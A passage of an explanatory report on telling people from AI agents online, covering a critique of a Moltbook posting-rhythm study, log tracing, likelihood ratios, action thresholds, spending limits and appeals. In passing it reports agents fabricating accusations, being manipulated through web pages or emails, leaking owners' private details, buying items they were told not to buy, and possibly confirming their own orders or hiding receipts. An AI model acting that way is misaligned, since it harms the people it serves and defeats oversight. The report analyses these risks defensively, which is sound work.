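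### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

Researchers studying Moltbook had no access to operators' instructions, which is why Li relied on posting rhythm to separate self-running accounts from human-steered ones.

Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each account's posts, which is higher when the gaps are more uneven. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.16, while gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours give about 1.1.

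| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Ambiguous |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

These 9,838 accounts are only 18% of the total, because the other 82% had posted fewer than five times.

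Li then traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of AI consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None began with a clearly regular account, and Li judged four of the six to be human-driven. This is useful evidence against reports that agents had spontaneously founded a religion, but the method has serious problems.

An agent can run on a perfect schedule and still post irregularly. Suppose it wakes every four hours but posts only if it finds something worth discussing. If it posts on a fraction *p* of its visits, independently each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. It has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous, even if no person ever intervenes.

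The shutdown creates a bigger problem because the method, as described, discards only gaps of less than a second, so the long gap while the site was offline stays in the data. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 30 such gaps and one of 44 hours, would have a coefficient of about 1.3, and the method would classify it as human-influenced. The study's own start and end times put the shutdown at nearly 68 hours, which would raise the coefficient to about 1.9.

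This also weakens the study's main test, which relied on irregular accounts dominating the first hours after the restart. The gap itself would tend to make any account that had also posted before the shutdown look irregular. The comparison figure is also puzzling, because Li gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 36.9%, while the table puts 54.8% of accounts above 1.0.

The study also contradicts itself about who came back first. It reports in one passage that human-operated accounts returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did because they needed no manual reconfiguration, even though the restart had reset every agent's login.

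No other evidence confirms the timing labels either. Promotional language and the characteristics of owners' Twitter accounts had almost no statistical association with timing. Li interprets this as a sign that they measure different things, which may be right, but it leaves the labels unsupported. Li acknowledges having no accounts with known answers to test against, that an operator could imitate a schedule, and that errors may remain because the work took less than three weeks.

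Tracing themes has a similar weakness. Li counted a theme as probably human-driven if its first author posted irregularly or if its share of posts fell by more than half after the restart. But references to "my human" fell by almost three-quarters, and Li attributes those to the site's own suggestions to agents. A theme's decline therefore doesn't show that people had been driving it.

Changes to the site can also alter posting rhythm. *Form Without Function* identified six changes over 40 days to the instructions Moltbook gave agents, and links a March redesign to a halving of daily posts. It also describes a default cycle of 30 minutes, while Li assumed four hours or more. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found modestly more posts between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC. It suggests that this reflects when people start their agents, but a person can start an agent without choosing what it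 posts.

Timing is better at showing that software did the posting, or that several accounts belong together. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account whose comments of 500 to 760 characters sometimes arrived thousandths of a second apart, which rules out typing. Li found four accounts that produced 32% of the comments in the initial period. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and almost all of their activity fell on one day. A shared script is the obvious explanation, though their comments were more varied than Li expected from a single operator.

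*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows Li's measure. It treats regular timing as "automation-consistent" and combines it with signs of formulaic text. This use is safer because it concerns whether software was involved, not who decided what the software did.

### When someone says the AI did it

The resident's defence costs nothing to make and may be true. The council can test it by tracing where the accusation against the collector first appears in the agent's records:

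| First appearance of the accusation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A message that the resident typed | The resident decided to make it |
| A draft that the resident approved | The agent proposed it and the resident accepted it, perhaps without reading |
| A web page or email that the agent read | Someone else supplied it, by accident or to manipulate the agent |
| The model's output, with no earlier source | The agent invented it |

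The last explanation depends on the log being complete. The resident might have given the instruction outside the log, by voice, in another app or by editing a settings file. If the agent ran on the resident's computer with an open-weight model, no AI company has a second copy of the log, and the resident could have deleted or changed the only one. If an AI company has a copy, the council should compare the two. A message missing from the resident's version would be strong evidence against the defence.

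Asking the agent why it made the accusation is much less useful. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action it has no record of, and the agent's owner can tell it what to answer. Reasoning that the agent wrote at the time is better evidence, but it may omit what influenced the result.

The council can't reliably look instead for the resident's own style, or for details that only the resident would know, because an agent could reproduce both. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features, such as topics, values, emotion and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had written no public description for the agent. Some of the resemblance could come from owners who secretly posted as their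 agents. But an agent that reads its owner's files and messages every day could also learn the owner's style and private details from them.

The same study found that 34.6% of the agents revealed sensitive personal information about their owners in public posts. So if the complaint mentions that the resident was in hospital during the second missed collection, an agent with access to the resident's calendar could have added that detail too.

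This is also a reason for the council to keep its request for logs narrow. An agent's full history may contain medical letters, bank statements and other people's messages. The council needs only the part from the first missed collection to the sending of the email, and any standing instructions in force at the time. If the resident doesn't want the council to read even that, an independent examiner could search it for the collector's name and report only what led to the accusation.

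## Combining the evidence and deciding what to do

When no single check settles who sent the bin complaint, the council can combine several. The usual tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule that courts can use:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

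In court, the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or jury supplies the starting odds. Similarly, the maker of a watermark detector could tell the council how often the detector finds marks in different kinds of text, but the council has to estimate how many of its complaints come from agents.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the complaint arrives through the council's web form. The council finds a watermark in the text, then checks the session data and finds that the visit looks automated.

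| | Unaided person | AI-assisted person | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share of complaints | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of finding a watermark | 1% | 50% | 60% |
| **Probability after the watermark** | 3% | 83% | 14% |
| Chance that the session looks automated | 1% | 2% | 80% |
| **Probability after both** | 0.2% | 13% | 87% |

Suppose there are 10,000 complaints, of which unaided people sent 6,000, AI-assisted people 3,500 and agents 500. The detector finds a watermark in 60 of the complaints from unaided people, 1,750 of those from AI-assisted people and 300 of those from agents. About 276 of these 2,110 watermarked complaints also come from sessions that look automated. Agents sent 240 of the 276, or 87%.

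A watermark in the text is 50 times as likely if a person used AI as if they worked unaided, but only 1.2 times as likely if an agent acted as if a person used AI. An automated-looking session is 40 times as likely from an agent as from a person using AI. Investigators can therefore use evidence about the text to detect AI use, and evidence about the session to distinguish an agent from a person using AI.

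The second half of that lesson depends on the 2% in the table. A resident who tells an agent "send this complaint" counts as an AI-assisted person, but the session will look automated. Suppose one in five AI-assisted people did this, and 80% of their sessions looked automated. The probability of an autonomous agent would then fall from 87% to 44%. Session evidence shows that software was in control. It shows that software also made the decision only if few people give such exact instructions.

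### How the calculation can go wrong

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose agents make 5% of visits, and the council looks for two signs: no mouse movement, and text that appears all at once. Each sign occurs in 80% of agents' visits and 2% of people's. If the council treats the signs as independent, it will calculate a 99% chance that a visit with both is an agent's. But voice control software can produce both signs when a disabled resident visits. If the two signs always occur together, the second adds no information, and the correct figure is 68%.

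AI-text detectors can share errors too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven flagged 18 of the essays. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all seven to flag no more than about three. Those detectors are old, but the experiment shows why agreement between similar detectors can be weak confirmation.

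One solution is to use past cases to estimate how much each signal adds to the others. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) does this with logistic regression, a statistical method that combines several systems' scores into one likelihood ratio. The method can give little extra weight to a signal that mostly repeats another, but it needs many cases with known answers, which few councils have. A simpler precaution is to use only the best signal from the text and the best from the session.

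The starting shares may also be guesses. If agents sent 1% of complaints and AI-assisted people 39%, the final probability of an agent would be 55%. If agents sent 20% and AI-assisted people 30%, it would be 97%. The council can run the calculation with a low guess and a high guess. If both lead to the same decision, the council doesn't need a better estimate.

An operator who adapts can make the result badly wrong by choosing a model without a watermark and adding realistic mouse movements. Under the table's figures, a complaint with no watermark and an ordinary-looking session has only a 0.5% chance of coming from an agent. If every agent's operator had taken these precautions, the correct figure would be about 6%, slightly higher than the starting share, and the council would have been wrong to treat the lack of evidence as reassurance.

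The calculation also divides the probability only among the explanations in the table, which leaves out a fixed-script bot and a neighbour using the resident's account. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) advises experts who are asked whether a particular person wrote a text to consider AI involvement as a competing explanation, report their uncertainty, and test their methods on the same kind of writing.

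### Which question each check can answer

This table returns to the four questions about words, device, account and decision. It assumes a positive result that nobody has forged.

| Check | What produced the words or file? | What operated the device? | Who holds the account or key? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice or label | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Text or image watermark | Yes | No | No | No |
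| Signed origin record | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI-text detector | Partly | No | No | No |
| Browser and behaviour signals, CAPTCHAs | No | Partly | No | No |
| Signed agent request | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Password or one-time code | No | No | Partly | No |
| Identity document or government wallet | No | No | Yes | No |
| Personhood credential | No | No | Partly | No |
| Delegation token | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
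| Payment mandate | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the user approved the exact purchase |
| Agent's instructions and logs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if complete |

A "yes" may still be an incomplete answer. A watermark, for example, doesn't show how much of the text the model wrote. A personhood credential is marked "partly" because it doesn't name its holder.

Only the last three checks help determine who decided, and each depends on a record of what the person asked for or allowed. Ten checks on the words and the device can't replace that record, even when combined.

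Schnell separates four claims that people often confuse: a text resembles AI writing, AI produced it, a particular person used AI, and that person broke a rule. Each claim after the first needs additional evidence. Even when a teacher is certain that a student used a chatbot, the teacher has to check whether the assignment allowed it.

### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

The answer depends on the cost of each kind of error:

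| Decision | Cost of acting against someone wrongly | Cost of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| A forum moderator removes a suspected agent's post | A member loses a post, which the moderator can restore | An agent's post stays up |
| A bank blocks a suspicious payment | A customer can't pay a bill | An intruder takes money, which the bank may have to repay |
| An editor publicly accuses a writer of using AI | A writer's reputation suffers, perhaps permanently | Readers get AI prose under a person's name |

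If correct decisions cost nothing, *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the threshold for acting as:

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

At that probability, acting and doing nothing have the same expected harm. A moderator who thinks removing a member's post is three times as bad as leaving up an agent's post should remove a post only if the probability that an agent wrote it is above 75%. An editor who thinks a false accusation is 99 times as bad as missing a real case needs to be 99% sure before making an accusation.

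In the worked example, the moderator could remove a post at a probability of 87%. The editor cares about the words and usually has no session data. With the same starting shares, if the text has a watermark, there is a 97% chance that the writer used AI or an agent wrote it. That is enough to ask for drafts but not to make a public accusation, because accusing the wrong writer does much more harm than asking them for drafts.

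A bank can measure the costs of its mistakes in money. Suppose a customer's account is about to send $400 to a new payee. If the bank wrongly blocks the payment, it loses $20 in phone calls and goodwill. If it allows a payment that the customer didn't authorise, it loses $400. Blocking is therefore better than allowing once the probability that the payment is unauthorised exceeds 20 ÷ 420, or about 5%. Asking the customer to confirm costs $1, so if that always stops an unauthorised payment, the bank should ask once the probability reaches 1 ÷ 400, or 0.25%.

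Now suppose the customer didn't authorise 1% of the payments that agents make, compared with 0.1% of those that people make. (These numbers are invented too.) Even if the bank were certain an agent was in control, it should ask for confirmation rather than block the payment. If a person were in control, it should let the payment through without asking. The bank needs the probability that the customer didn't authorise the payment, which is very different from the probability that software made it.

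Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Mills's sources say that many banks can't tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. Blocking makes more sense if the bank considers everything an agent could do with a customer's login. If $40,000 is at risk and an error still costs $20, the threshold for blocking falls to 0.05%. But a customer who relies on an agent loses more than $20 if the bank blocks it permanently.

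The right threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that US law makes banks reimburse customers for unauthorised transactions, apart from a modest capped amount that the customer may have to bear. But a banking source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) says that a transaction can't be considered unauthorised if the customer shared the login. If that is right, the customer could lose $400 while the bank loses almost nothing. A bank that counted only its own losses would then set its threshold too high to protect its customers.

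Inaccurate probabilities or incoherent costs can also produce a bad threshold. The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* considers unlikely. The bank should check that about 5 in every 100 payments it scores at 5% are unauthorised. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns against economically incoherent costs. For example, if the bank counted $400 as a gain when it stops a theft and as a loss when it doesn't, it would treat a $400 difference as $800.

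### Limiting the action instead of identifying the sender

In the payment example, if asking for confirmation is easy enough, the bank can ask before every risky payment and worry less about who or what is in control. *Know Your Agent*, an August 2026 briefing by Loosemore, recommends this approach. When an agent identifies itself, the service should check who runs it and what its principal has allowed. For any action with serious consequences, the service should cap spending, ask for fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the action, whether or not an agent has identified itself.

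Suppose the council sells extra bin collections for £40. It could limit each household to one a week, ask the resident to approve each order, send a receipt and allow cancellation until the day before. If an agent ordered a collection by mistake, the resident could refuse to approve it or cancel it later, and the council wouldn't need to know that an agent was involved.

An agent may have access to the resident's accounts. If it can read the resident's texts, it could confirm its own order with a texted code, so the council should ask for approval on a screen that the agent can't operate, like AP2's trusted surface. An agent that manages the resident's inbox might archive the receipt before the resident sees it, so the council should send the receipt some other way.

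In *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed*, Loosemore (2026) describes having an agent buy a replacement saw blade with a temporary virtual card linked to only £20. The purchase worked. The spending cap limited how much money he could lose, but it didn't protect the contents of his email, which he had let the agent access so it could find out which saw he owned.

Limits on an agent can cover more than payment amounts. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* lists approved payees, frequency, duration and a reliable way to withdraw permission. Mills reports that most banks allow agents only to read account information or are moving towards that policy. Read-only access prevents an agent from moving money, but a hijacked agent could still leak the customer's balance.

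Asking for confirmation too often encourages people to approve requests without checking them, and makes agents less useful. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that an agent that asks about every small action turns shopping back into a manual checkout. Cequence would save extra checks for riskier actions, such as those involving new payees or changes to who controls an account, according to Pogorelec.

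Receipts also have limits, because an ordinary one doesn't connect a charge to the task the agent was given. In an example from Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), a person tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without making that connection, though a signed mandate would make it. The person's best protection is a shop that accepts returns.

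Loosemore's briefing is inconsistent about unidentified agents. Its diagram requires a signature for entry, but according to its text, many agents will use a customer's ordinary browser and show no sign of being software. The signature rule can therefore work only for a separate channel that agents choose to use, and the limits have to apply to everyone, including people who never use an agent.

### Why limits don't protect public debate

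Limits suit payments and account changes because the account holder usually wants to prevent the harm. In a public consultation, though, the account holder may be causing the harm. Someone who sends 500 comments under invented names will confirm each one and has no reason to reverse any.

The value of an opinion also depends on whose it is. A £40 payment is worth the same to a council whether a person or an agent makes it. But if a researcher wants to know what residents think about bin collections, an agent's invented answers are useless, even if it completes only one survey. A shop can limit the number of reviews by accepting them only from buyers, but a buyer can still ask an agent to praise a kettle that nobody has used.

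In an online vote, the organiser can't let people reverse their votes after the result, and a receipt that proved how someone voted would make it easier to buy votes. A personhood credential could enforce one vote per person, but the holder could still let an agent decide how to vote.

Governments have mostly responded to surges of AI-written submissions in other ways. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* found that governments had added an obstacle in 14 of its 84 cases. In one case, Japanese authorities blocked comments on an energy plan by IP address. Such measures are quick and seem to work, but fees and in-person appointments particularly deter people who are poor or less able to use digital services. Blocking an IP address can also exclude everyone in a shared house or office.

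Loosemore's *The end to governing in prose* (2026) explains why these surges are hard to manage. Many public services have treated the effort of writing a claim as a sign of sincerity, and AI removes that effort. Loosemore suggests that the government should, with people's consent, use what it already knows about them to offer them what they are entitled to, and ask them to correct any mistakes. That could work for some benefits, but the council can't know residents' opinions before it asks.

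In a consultation, the council can count people separately from considering their arguments. To find out how many residents support fortnightly collections, it needs to verify that respondents are residents or survey a random sample of known addresses. When someone raises a good point about a possible problem, such as nappies or narrow streets, the council can consider it once, whether one person or 500 agents sent it. It can check the original complaint about missed collections against the lorry's records.

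### Notice and appeal for people judged to be machines

Any check applied to enough people will wrongly treat some of them as software. Loosemore writes in a briefing that a service should refuse politely, give a reason and let the person challenge the result. If the message is "We couldn't accept this form because the text appeared all at once" rather than "Suspicious activity detected", a resident who uses dictation software knows what to challenge. A very detailed explanation could help an attacker, so the council might name the type of evidence but not the exact threshold.

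The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to give users reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, and can't decide those complaints using automated systems alone.

An appeal needs different evidence from that used in the original decision. Running a disputed essay through a second detector may only repeat the first one's mistake, as it would have done for the 18 essays that seven detectors flagged. Schnell suggests checking drafts, notes and records of sources, or asking the writer to explain the work in person, which lets the editor follow up on a surprising answer. But someone can fabricate drafts, and a nervous writer or one speaking a second language may explain genuine work badly. A writer shouldn't lose an appeal only because they kept no drafts.

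A resident whose mouse movements looked automated has no drafts to show as evidence. The council could let them confirm the complaint by phone or through an existing account. It shouldn't make them solve a CAPTCHA, disclose a disability or upload a passport to report a missed bin. While the resident appeals, the council can accept the complaint provisionally, because sending a lorry to check costs little. A bank may reasonably hold a large payment until it has contacted the customer.

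AI also makes appeals easier to write, so an appeals system that accepts unlimited text can be overwhelmed just like the original service. A short form or a single confirmation is quicker for the resident and easier for the council to handle.

The number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of how often a check is wrong. Suppose a council's check wrongly blocks 100 residents, and only 10 appeal. Even if all 10 win, the council learns of only 10 errors. It could estimate the real number by letting a random sample of suspicious visits through and contacting those residents afterwards, including some who use assistive tools.
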